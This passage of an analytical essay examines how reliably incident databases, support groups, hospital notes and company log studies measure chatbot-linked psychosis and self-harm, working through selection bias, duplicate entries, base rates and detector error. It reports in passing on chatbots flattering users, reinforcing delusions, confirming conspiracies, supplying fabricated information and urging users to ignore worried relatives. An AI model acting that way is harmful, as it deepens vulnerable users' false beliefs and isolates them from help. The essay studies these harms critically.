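Publicity also makes people more likely to report harms that resemble those already in the news. Michigan Public reported that a man named James read the *New York Times* article about Allan Brooks and soon contacted the support group it mentioned. The article suggested an explanation for what had happened to him and told him where to report it. It would be less helpful to a reader whose experience was nothing like Brooks's. James and Brooks now both moderate the group, so the first stories newcomers hear are likely to be similar too.

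A trait that is common among reporters may therefore be rare among victims. The relationship is simple if we write it in odds:

odds of the trait among reporters = odds of the trait among victims × (reporting probability with the trait ÷ reporting probability without it)

Suppose a third of victims have some trait, and victims with the trait are three times as likely to report as those without it. The odds of having the trait are then 1 to 2 among all victims but 3 to 2 among reporters, so 60% of reporters have it. That figure overstates the trait's share among all victims, even if every report is honest and the number of reports is very large.

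### Were the victims already ill?

This matters for one of the main disputes about AI psychosis, whether chatbots harm healthy people or mostly affect people who were already ill. More than 60% of the Human Line Project's members have reported no history of mental illness. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander sorted 60 cases that his readers described among people close to them. In 19 cases, the person already had a psychotic illness before using the chatbot. Another 19 people had other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories, and readers mentioned no earlier psychotic illness or other risk factor for the remaining 22. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hospital records in Tennessee and found that 25 of the 28 patients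 had taken psychiatric medication.

| Source | How a case gets in | Figure on earlier illness |
|---|---|---|
| Human Line Project | The person or a relative joins a support group | Over 60% report no mental illness |
| Astral Codex Ten | A blog reader knows about the case and describes it | 32% had a psychotic illness; 37% had no known risk factor |
| Bergson and colleagues | A patient in psychiatric care has a psychosis diagnosis, and staff note the chatbot use | 89% had taken psychiatric medication |

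The support group's figure is probably too high for victims in general. When someone with a long history of schizophrenia becomes delusional while using ChatGPT, the family already has an explanation and usually a doctor, so they have less reason to look for a group about AI. Stigma also pushes the figure up. A man from Toronto told Harrison Dupré that people who post about their delusions hear that they "must have had some pre-existing condition". Those who do have one can expect others to blame it for the delusions, so they may stay away from the group or not mention the condition. Some members may also have had an undiagnosed illness.

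The hospital's figure has the opposite problem. Only people already receiving mental health care could enter the study, so a high rate of psychiatric medication was close to guaranteed. The rate was high in both of Bergson and colleagues' comparison groups. Sixteen of 17 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use had taken such medication, as had 24 of 28 whose delusions featured AI without any recorded chatbot use. The published table also does not separate medicines that patients took before the episode from those that doctors prescribed because of it.

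Friends and relatives are more likely to know about a dramatic illness than about a prescription, and Alexander counted a risk factor only if the reader mentioned one. His 22 people with no known risk factor therefore probably include some who had one their friends didn't know about.

Much of the apparent conflict also comes from differences in what was measured. "No mental illness", "no psychotic illness" and "no psychiatric medication" are different standards, and a person treated for depression ten years ago would meet only the second. The survey and hospital figures are much closer on psychosis alone. In the survey, 41 of the 60 people (68%) had no known psychotic illness beforehand, and in the hospital, 17 of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. Headlines could therefore describe the same 28 patients either as mostly people with a psychiatric history or as mostly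 people who had never been psychotic before.

The most useful comparison is between people who came in by the same route. First episodes made up 61% of the hospital's AI psychosis cases, compared with 18% of the patients with harmless chatbot use and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. Everyone in all three groups was a psychiatric patient, so that can't explain the difference. The difference could still reflect what staff write down, since a doctor may ask a newly psychotic patient more questions about the previous month than a patient they have known for years.

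This evidence doesn't show that most victims were healthy or that nearly all of them were ill. But all three sources include some people with no known history of psychosis, and selection alone can't explain the existence of those cases.

### Counting entries

The number of entries in a database can differ greatly from the number of events they describe. For an analysis of trends, Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The model found two entries for 2024, each about one suicide, and 12 for 2025, which it estimated to contain between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

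That is a rise of at least 5,000-fold in a year, but counting only individual cases, the total went from two to six. Mengesha and colleagues read the 12 entries and found that six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three reported safety tests in which a chatbot had given a tester a dangerous answer. The other three were composite entries: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters; a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking; and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The OpenAI statement and the assessment account for the jump.

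The OpenAI entry is particularly unsuitable for a count of harms. A user with suicidal thoughts who talks to ChatGPT is exposed to this harm, but suffers it only if the reply is bad. Most of these users therefore belong in the count of people exposed, but the search counted them as harms.

Duplicates were a bigger problem in the OECD's monitor. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing composite entries and repeats left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. The three cases involved four harms because one was a murder-suicide. The OECD's software groups related articles within a four-day window, so an article about a lawsuit months after a death can become a new incident. A case that stays in the news for a year can produce many entries, and the most shocking cases stay in the news longest.

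A bigger database does not necessarily contain more cases of a particular harm. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the OECD's monitor listed 9,218 incidents, not counting hazards, and the AIID listed 1,460. Yet for chatbots and self-harm in 2025, the AIID had six individual cases and the OECD's monitor had three.

Mengesha and colleagues treat incident counts as a minimum, reasoning that the true amount of harm can't be lower than what a database has recorded. This is sound if duplicates, composite entries and safety tests have been removed and there is reason to believe the individual allegations. Without those checks, the OECD monitor's minimum for 2025 would have been 77, although it held only three distinct cases. Mengesha and colleagues reply that so much harm goes unreported that even an inflated count is probably below the true number. That is very likely right for chatbots and self-harm,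 but the argument relies on an estimate of unreported cases, which the database can't provide.

Careful merging of records can also hide harm. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 duplicates to reach 487. Their rules count a campaign of attacks as one record, however many victims it had. This is a reasonable way to count events, but it makes the number of records a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

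### When no reports is evidence of no harm

A lack of reports counts against a harm only if the harm would probably have led to reports. If N harms occur, and each independently has a probability q of reaching a database, the probability of no reports at all is:

P(no reports) = (1 − q)^N

With the invented figures for the six filters, q is 53% for a sudden, public harm. The chance that four such harms would all go unreported is only about 5%, so an empty database would be good evidence that very few had occurred. For the slow, private harm, q is 0.07%, and about 4,100 harms could occur before the chance of an empty database fell to 5%. As a rough rule, when q is small and there are no reports, more than 3/q harms are unlikely to have occurred. The rule is of little use when q is unknown, as it usually is for a new harm.

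Mengesha and colleagues list a fatal collision that a regulator investigates among the events most likely to enter a database, so a year with no recorded fatal crash of a driverless car would be evidence that none happened. The same inference would be very weak for a harm such as a chatbot making someone a little more isolated.

Some types of harm have a count of zero because of the way researchers sort the cases. Jiao and colleagues' list of harms to children includes "Anxiety / distress", and none of the 1,331 incidents has that code. Children's anxiety is hard to report, but there are also two explanations in how the incidents were coded. The list has another code, "Emotional distress", whose description includes anxiety, and 36 incidents were given that code. Each incident could also have only one code for the harm to the child, so a girl who was terrified after classmates shared fake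 nude pictures of her would normally be counted only under sexualisation.

Laws that require companies to report harms should raise the chance that a harm is reported, but the public can draw conclusions from an absence of reports only if it can see the reports that are filed. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, who have no duty to publish or combine the reports. California's law on frontier AI, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few developers and extreme events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control, and Mengesha and colleagues note that neither requires public disclosure. An empty public record under these laws could mean that nothing happened, that nothing met the definition, or that reports were filed but not published.

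The same problem arises within individual reports. For 390 of the 487 records in the agent registry, the sources don't establish whether a safeguard held or failed. Kumar and colleagues code missing information about safeguards as unknown rather than assuming there was no safeguard. If a news story doesn't mention a chatbot user's psychiatric history, that history should also be treated as unknown, since the reporter may not have asked about it.

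## How many cases to expect if AI had no effect

About a billion people use chatbots, and in any group that large some people will become delusional or suicidal during a year, whatever software they use. The cases would suggest that chatbots raise the rate of harm only if there were more of them than coincidence would produce.

Ignoring this is a form of what Alyssa Vance called the "Chinese robber fallacy", which means attacking a group over a problem that other groups have just as badly. Scott Alexander developed the idea in the Slate Star Codex post *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015). There are over a billion Chinese people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, someone who dislikes them can give a million true examples. Reciting one every ten seconds for twelve hours a day would take nearly eight months, and the listener would still have no reason to think that Chinese people rob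 more than anyone else. Alexander, who says he chose cardiologists because one had recently yelled at him, opens the post with a long list of cardiologists in trouble for offences including fraud, sexual harassment and hiring a hitman to kill a rival.

### Masley's argument

The blogger Andy Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, applied similar reasoning to chatbots. About 24 million people worldwide have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder. Masley cites a study in which 25–39% of patients with schizophrenia and 15–22% of those with mania or bipolar disorder had religious delusions. That gives 12 to 18 million people, and he uses the higher figure, or 1 person in 444. If a billion people use chatbots every week and the same rate applies to them, about 2.25 million of them are prone to religious delusions.

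Masley compares this with the number of people who reportedly believe that a chatbot is God, which he puts at 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 users. There are 225 prone users for every believer, so he doesn't find the stories surprising. He argues that thousands of people could equally come to believe that God was speaking to them through YouTube's recommendations, and nobody would conclude that YouTube had made them ill.

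Masley says his numbers are very rough, but his conclusion doesn't require accurate ones. Even if he overestimated the prone users tenfold and underestimated the believers tenfold, prone users would still outnumber believers, 225,000 to 100,000. The argument does depend on four assumptions: that chatbot users resemble the general population, that the cases come from people already prone to delusions, that those people would have fallen ill anyway, and that the reported number of cases is close to the true one.

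Chatbot users probably differ from the general population, but it is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the estimate. People who are lonely or sleeping badly may be both more prone to psychosis and more likely to talk to a chatbot at night, while some people with severe schizophrenia may rarely use one. Masley's margin is large enough that an error of a factor of two or three in either direction would barely weaken his argument.

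The assumption that the cases come from prone people is only partly right. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* describes 12 patients whom the San Francisco psychiatrist Keith Sakata had seen in hospital with severe psychotic symptoms after obsessive chatbot use. Many had risk factors, but these included drug use, pregnancy and infection, none of which Masley's 1 in 444 covers. In Astral Codex Ten's survey, only 19 of the 60 people were known to have had a psychotic illness beforehand. Masley could widen his definition of "prone" to include the rest, but a wider definition makes it less plausible that everyone who meets it was heading for a breakdown.

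The main dispute is therefore over the third assumption, that the people affected would have fallen ill anyway. Sakata agrees with Masley that people arrive with vulnerabilities and that AI "isn't causing psychosis", but he thinks chatbots make the illness come on faster and more severely. He compares them to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer but don't give it to every smoker. If he is right, Masley's 2.25 million prone users are the people most in danger from chatbots. If chatbots pushed 1% of them a year into an episode they would otherwise have avoided, that would add 22,500 cases a year.

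A person can also be prone to an illness without being about to have it. Alexander describes a typical case in which someone's bipolar disorder has been under control for years, until a big report at work keeps them up for a few nights and triggers a manic episode. Without the report, they might have stayed well that year. A chatbot that kept them up until dawn discussing their theory of the universe could plausibly trigger an episode in the same way.

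Masley replies that the trouble begins earlier, when someone becomes interested in mysticism or conspiracy theories, often because of a mental health episode that has already started. Without ChatGPT, he argues, they would have found similar material through Google, and communities to encourage them. This is surely true of some people. But a commenter on *LLM-induced craziness and base rates*, a repost of Masley's argument on a discussion forum, points out that a chatbot differs because a delusional person can ask it about the advice of friends or relatives who try to intervene, and it may give persuasive reasons to ignore them.

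The figure of 10,000 believers has the least support. Masley took it from an article headlined "Tens of Thousands of AI Users Now Believe ChatGPT Is God", most of which was behind a paywall. The part he could read cited a Reddit user's warning about "thousands" of people with spiritual delusions. He acknowledges that nobody has good numbers. In another comment on the repost, a reader objects that assuming 10,000 means assuming the problem is small, since chatbots might be validating the delusions of all 2.25 million prone users. The reader expected the number to be very low but did not think anyone knew. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. That would be 560,000 of its 800 million users at the time, though most of them may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

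### Expected new cases of psychosis

Masley also compares two different kinds of quantity. His 2.25 million figure is for people with a long-term tendency, whether or not they are having an episode, while the press stories are about new episodes. A better comparison would use the yearly incidence of first episodes.

Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled the published research on adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people per year. For a billion users over one year:

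expected cases = 1,000,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 266,000

So if chatbots had no effect on anyone, roughly 270,000 of their users would still develop a psychotic disorder each year, or about 730 a day. Many of them would presumably type some of their delusions into a chatbot.

This estimate is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the pooled rate runs from 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, or 220,000 to 317,000 cases among a billion users. Rates also differ greatly by place, and 140 of the 177 studies that Jongsma and colleagues reviewed came from Europe, whereas chatbot users live all over the world and include teenagers. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders*, a study of six countries, found a lower rate of 21.4 per 100,000, which would give 214,000 cases. These figures count only first episodes, so relapses among people who were already ill would add to them.

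The Human Line Project had 414 cases in May 2026 after more than a year of collecting. At the expected rate, a billion people would produce that many new psychotic disorders in less than 14 hours. The group's cases therefore can't show that chatbots cause any psychosis beyond what would have happened anyway. They can't show the opposite either. If all 414 were new psychotic disorders from a single year, which is generous, they would fit any of these situations:

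| Effect of chatbots on new psychosis | New cases a year among a billion users | Difference from no effect | Share of cases that must reach the group to give 414 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 10% | 239,400 | −26,600 | 0.17% |
| No effect | 266,000 | 0 | 0.16% |
| Raise it by 10% | 292,600 | +26,600 | 0.14% |
| Double it | 532,000 | +266,000 | 0.08% |

Nobody knows the reporting probability to within a factor of ten, let alone to a few hundredths of a percentage point. A 10% rise would mean about 27,000 more people becoming psychotic each year, but it would not be recognisable in the group's total. Hospital statistics might not reveal it either, because 27,000 is well within the uncertainty in the expected number of cases.

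If chatbots had caused all 10,000 of Masley's cases within one year, they would have raised the number of new psychotic disorders among users by only about 4%. That would still be 10,000 people who would otherwise have been well. Masley has a good argument against inferring an epidemic from anecdotes. But he also concludes that the problem isn't worth worrying about, which requires evidence that chatbots cause few extra cases, and a high base rate doesn't show that.

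Psychosis may also not be the right thing to count. The blogger DaystarEld argues in *Folie a Machine* that many of the people affected would never reach an emergency room. They mostly keep their jobs and hold normal conversations, but they can no longer take in evidence against one consuming idea, such as a grand theory of physics. A psychiatry resident who had been sceptical of AI psychosis commented that the essay made him take it more seriously, because he wouldn't expect to see these people in a clinic. He suggested the psychiatric term "over-valued idea", for a belief that someone holds far too strongly but can still be argued with.

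If so, 270,000 is the wrong baseline for many of the reported cases. Of Alexander's 60 cases, only 6 were people with no known risk factors who seemed to have become fully psychotic. Another 16 had no known risk factors and had merely become odd, for instance by taking up crystals or amateur mathematics. No health service counts new cases of this kind, but Alexander suspects there were millions of such people before chatbots. Alexander mentions a relative who had long worked on a quantum theory of evolution and returned to it after a break of some years, apparently with help from a chatbot. Someone who met the relative now might well blame the chatbot for the whole theory.

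### Expected suicides

Official suicide rates allow a similar calculation. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) reports the World Health Organization's latest estimate of 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or 8.9 per 100,000 people after adjusting for age. At that rate, about 89,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year, or around 1,700 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. A 10% increase would mean 8,900 more deaths a year. This estimate is also rough, because 73% of suicides occur in low- and middle-income countries, and chatbot users may be younger or richer than average.

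Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made much the same estimate in a September 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s interview on The Tucker Carlson Show* (2025). He said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, so perhaps 1,500 users a week were killing themselves. His starting figure is slightly high, since the WHO total that Fortune (2025) printed alongside his remarks, about 720,000 a year, is just under 14,000 a week.

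Altman then said that these people "probably talked about it" with ChatGPT and that the company "probably didn't save their lives". The calculation can't support the first claim, because it only multiplies a suicide rate by a number of users and contains no information about what anyone discussed. It also isn't an estimate of deaths that ChatGPT caused, although a figure of 1,500 a week from the company's chief executive could easily be mistaken for one.

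Comparing the number of cases with the expected number can at best reveal a net effect. In the same interview, Altman said he hears all day about lives that ChatGPT has saved. If it prevented 5,000 suicides a year and contributed to 5,000 others, the total would match the base rate even though 5,000 of the people who died might otherwise have lived.

In January 2026, after Elon Musk amplified a post linking ChatGPT to at least nine deaths, Altman defended it by writing that it had nearly a billion users, some of whom might be in "very fragile mental states", as Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*. This is a fair point about rates, since nine deaths are a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands to expect each year. But according to NDTV (2026), Altman then said that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system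 made by Musk's company Tesla. He didn't say how far people had driven with Autopilot or how many would have died driving the same roads without it, so the 50 deaths are no better evidence about its safety than the nine are about ChatGPT's.

### Evidence that a high base rate can't explain away

A count of genuine cases can prove an excess on its own only if it is larger than the total number expected by coincidence. For psychosis, that means documenting more than about 270,000 cases in a year, which no support group will do. For an outcome that almost never happens without AI, a handful of cases might be enough. If coincidence would produce an average of one case a year among all chatbot users, the chance of five or more in a year is about 0.4%.

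*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case study of new psychosis from the University of California, San Francisco, mentions a possible example, a person who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, a toxic salt, at a chatbot's suggestion. Hardly anyone takes sodium bromide today, so we would expect almost no cases of bromide psychosis if AI had no effect.

This method is easy to misuse, because any case looks unique if it is described in enough detail. Masley mentions a woman who had a religious delusion about Monster Energy drinks. Such delusions would have a base rate of zero if the drink didn't exist, but that doesn't mean the drink made her ill. The same reasoning applies to delusions about ChatGPT. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for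 over a century. A man who believes that ChatGPT is God might otherwise have believed that his radio was. The proper baseline is then all delusions of that severity, whatever they are about, and the expected number of those is large.

Unusual features of the delusions are harder to dismiss if they come from the software. A commenter on *Folie a Machine* observed that the theories people develop with chatbots tend to involve AI sentience, unity and harmony, and are less conspiratorial than the usual crank theory. If chatbots merely amplified what each person already believed, the theories should be more varied. DaystarEld replied that the models are all much alike, which would explain the shared themes, and that people who post about their experiences online are a selected group. The first point implies that the software influences what people come to believe, but leaves open whether they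 would otherwise have become deluded about something else.

Experiments on AI models don't require an estimate of how many cases to expect if AI had no effect, because they don't count ill people. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) tested how several models responded to delusional beliefs after long conversations, and found that some reinforced the delusions while others resisted. The number of vulnerable people can't explain that difference. The result shows that reinforcement is avoidable, but not how many people it makes ill.

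Reports could also reveal differences between products. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, whose writer gets many messages from people unsettled by conversations with a chatbot, says that "it's always ChatGPT specifically". This may reflect ChatGPT's popularity, since it draws about 71% of generative AI traffic according to PolitiFact. With that share, five unrelated cases would all involve ChatGPT 18% of the time by chance, and ten would do so about 3% of the time. A long unbroken run would therefore be some evidence of a difference between products, but the writer doesn't say how many messages there were. Traffic is also a poor measure of how many people have long, personal conversations with each product, and people who have read about "ChatGPT psychosis" may be more likely to write in if they used ChatGPT.

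Timing might also count against the base-rate argument. People fall ill all year round, so coincidence seems a poor explanation for cases that cluster just after a company changes its product. Bergson and colleagues found a high number of cases in their Tennessee hospital records after the release of GPT-4o, a model with a documented tendency to flatter users, but they say their design can't establish causation. Masley attributes clusters like this to growth in users. The movement of people with spiritual delusions about AI reportedly took off in April and May 2025, around the time that ChatGPT's weekly users doubled. Doubling the number of users would also double the number of prone users, and so the number of cases.

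Growth in users can explain only a roughly proportional rise in cases. If the number of users doubled while monthly cases went from 10 to 20, user growth could account for the whole rise. If cases went from 10 to 60 over the same period, cases per user would have tripled, so the harm must have become either more common among users or more likely to be reported.

Comparing users on the same dates would be more informative. A commenter on *You can get LLMs to say almost anything you want* suspects ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information between conversations and so may let the chatbot continue a delusion in a new chat instead of responding to the idea afresh. If that is right, breakdowns should be more common among people who have memory switched on than among similar people who have it off. Growth in the total number of users would not produce this gap, nor would a high base rate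 of psychosis if the two groups were equally prone to it beforehand.

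## Estimates from surveys, clinical records and platform logs

A percentage calculated from a collection of reports applies only to those reports. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) had pairs of clinicians read 185 accounts that people had submitted through the Human Line Project's web form, and found delusions in 55% of them.

In the collection, 32% of the accounts mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The rate is 55% among people who wrote about themselves and 9% among people described by someone else. The combined figure needs careful interpretation because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about diagnoses. The 55% figure is hard to reconcile with the group's statement that over 60% of its members have no history of mental illness.

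To estimate how common a harm is, researchers have to question a population of known size or search its records. OpenAI and Anthropic have searched their users' conversations, two hospital systems have searched patients' clinical notes, and several surveys have covered users, clinicians and people who know users.

### Possible signs of psychosis among ChatGPT users

The most widely quoted rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each 0.15% comes to 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

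Nobody had to come forward to be counted in OpenAI's estimate, which is a big advantage over a support group's form. But it is unclear what the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania had, because OpenAI's guide for recognising these conversations also covers milder signals such as isolated delusions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which asks whether AI psychosis is a distinct condition, notes that outsiders can't tell whether these people, 0.07% of users, had psychosis or only delusions associated with AI.

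Outsiders also can't tell whether ChatGPT harmed these users. A woman with schizophrenia who describes a frightening thought and gets a sensible answer counts the same as a man the chatbot has convinced that he is a prophet. The 0.07% is therefore closer to a measure of how many people who seem unwell are talking to ChatGPT than of harm.

The 64 million people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder make up about 0.8% of the world's population. If ChatGPT's users were typical, 0.07% would mean that about one in eleven users with these illnesses wrote something in a given week that looked like a symptom. That could easily happen if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's health, so the 0.07% figure is not surprisingly high.

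OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the flagged users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages that week would show such signs. If they sent ten times as many, it would be one in 70, so a few such messages in a week of heavy use might be enough for a user to be counted. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide because the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure (0.05%) includes implicit ones.

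These estimates are now more than a year old. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new rates, and the company seems not to have published any since. At the old rate, 900 million users would include 630,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

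### When most alarms are false

In a footnote, OpenAI explains that its detector has to trade precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) against recall (the share of real cases it flags). When real cases are rare, a detector that finds most of them will also raise many false alarms. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

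At that rate, 100 people in a million are truly ill. Imagine a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.05% of everyone else:

real cases flagged = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 500

precision = 90 / (90 + 500) ≈ 15%

The detector correctly classifies 99.95% of healthy users, but 85% of the people it flags are healthy. It flags 590 people in a million, or 0.059%, which is almost six times the true rate and close to OpenAI's figure of 0.07%.

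We can also work backwards from the share of users flagged:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

OpenAI hasn't published its detector's recall or false-alarm rate, so the values below are invented. If the 0.07% is simply the share of users flagged, very different true rates could have produced it.

| Recall | Healthy users wrongly flagged | True rate | Precision |
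|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 0.078% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.022% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.069% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 30% | none | 0.233% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.05% | 0.067% | 29% |

In the last row, the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the published rate would be about right even though 71% of the people flagged were healthy. A company might get a good estimate of the total from such a detector, but if it phoned the families of the people flagged, most of the calls would be about healthy people.

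OpenAI may have corrected its estimates for these errors, but it doesn't say so. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers only the chatbot's replies, not how accurately OpenAI counts users who are unwell. In a set of deliberately hard mental health tests, for instance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% after an update in October 2025.

Precision would be fairly easy to measure, since clinicians could read a few hundred flagged conversations and count the real cases. Recall is much harder to measure. The detector in the example misses 10 people among the 999,410 it doesn't flag, so reviewers would have to read the chats of about 100,000 unflagged users to find one missed case. People already struggle to review what the software flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep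 up with the disturbing messages.

Precision measured on one group of users also doesn't carry over to another. The software that Moore and colleagues used on the logs of 19 delusional users had a precision of 61%, in conversations where delusions were common. Its precision would be far lower on ordinary traffic, where there are many more healthy messages to flag by mistake for every real case.

Clinicians don't always agree on which cases are real. Pairs of clinicians who read the Human Line Project's accounts gave the same answer about delusions 71% of the time, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.52 out of 1. Morrin and colleagues suggest that short accounts written afterwards don't always describe how firmly a person held a belief. Chat logs date from the time, but someone who types that they are the chosen one may be certain of it, joking or writing a novel.

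### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Anthropic has published a much more detailed study of its own chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs, rather than for signs of illness in the user.

A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Failing to correct a wrong statistic would be mild. A severe rating meant Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. The larger model rated about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) as severe. In one cluster of these, Claude used phrases such as "SMOKING GUN" while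 treating technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy against the user.

The larger model also checked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. It found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. The 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052% accounts for sampling error but not labelling errors. The model checked moderate conversations for these signs as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 to get 63% does not give the share of severe conversations that led to a distorted belief.

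Neither figure is a rate of psychosis. The most common possible distortions were about what other people think or feel, for example when Claude declared that someone the user knew was clearly a narcissist. A claim like that could end a friendship even if nobody became delusional.

Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is a lenient test for a rare top category, since a moderate conversation rated as severe would pass. Their analysis of how the distortions arise uses 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe. If these were all the conversations with those ratings, about 6,000 were moderate, and mistakenly rating one in ten of that number as severe would account for more than half of the severe total.

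The first model also made the opposite error, dropping just over 10% of the conversations that should have gone through. Privacy rules meant the team could only rate each conversation on its own, and a delusion that grew over 20 chats might look harmless in each. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, because people may act on bad guidance without realising it, or never come back to tell Claude. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms could still outnumber them.

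Converting these rates into numbers of people requires knowing how the conversations were spread among users. If every user had ten conversations that week, the share of users affected would be 0.76% with one severe conversation per affected user, or 0.076% with all ten severe.

The mix of users also affects the result. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. For relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%. If more programmers used Claude, the overall rate would fall even if no one were any safer, which is one reason to be careful with the apparent rise over time that the paper also reports. A rate for emotional conversations alone would be more useful, but these are a small part of Claude's traffic, at 2.9% in an earlier Anthropic estimate that Moore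 and colleagues cite.

### Patients' notes in Tennessee and Denmark

Unlike the companies' data, hospital records are written by clinicians who have met the person. Bergson and colleagues searched progress notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where 215,712 people had received mental health care. They looked for words related to AI in notes from December 2022 to April 2026, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes to remove accidental matches.

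Seventy-three patients remained, including 28 whose psychosis seemed to have worsened with chatbot use. The two raters agreed 86% of the time, and a third researcher settled their disagreements. Dividing 28 by 215,712 gives the published rate of 0.013%.

Only patients with a psychotic disorder could count as cases in that fraction, but its denominator of 215,712 includes people who came for depression, anxiety or anything else. Bergson and colleagues describe their estimate as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, which would require dividing by the number of patients who had one, but they don't give that number. If it were 10,000, the rate would be 0.28%, more than 20 times as high as their estimate.

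A bigger weakness is that the records show chatbot use only if someone mentioned it and a member of staff wrote it down. Over more than three years, during which ChatGPT launched and grew to hundreds of millions of users, the team found only 17 patients with psychosis whose notes described harmless use, and there must have been many more. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of psychotherapy patients in Germany, reports that 25% to 50% of people in various surveys use chatbots for their mental health, but that there are hardly any estimates for patients. The Vanderbilt study therefore has a denominator of 215,712 patients but no measure of how many of them had used a chatbot.

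Olsen and colleagues had released a similar study from Denmark in November 2025. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". PsyPost reports that the search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and discussed any disagreements. They concluded that chatbot use had apparently harmed 38 patients, or 0.07% of the total. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them (0.02% of the total), and other problems included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

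The rate for delusions is 0.02% in the Danish study and 0.013% in the Tennessee study. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two studies used much the same method, so this comparison is fairer than most, but the rates may be similar only because Danish and American staff record chatbot use about equally often.

The ratio of 38 to 126 also doesn't show that chatbots harm 30% of the patients who use them, because staff have more reason to mention chatbot use that seems to have caused trouble than use that seems harmless. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, believes it found only the tip of the iceberg. He is probably right that it missed many cases, but the notes can't be used to work out how many.

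The OECD's incident database includes the Danish study as a composite entry. The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), classes the study as an incident and asserts that chatbot use has "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Aarhus University emphasises that the study does not document a direct causal relationship, and mentions suicidal thoughts but no suicides.

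### Asking about friends

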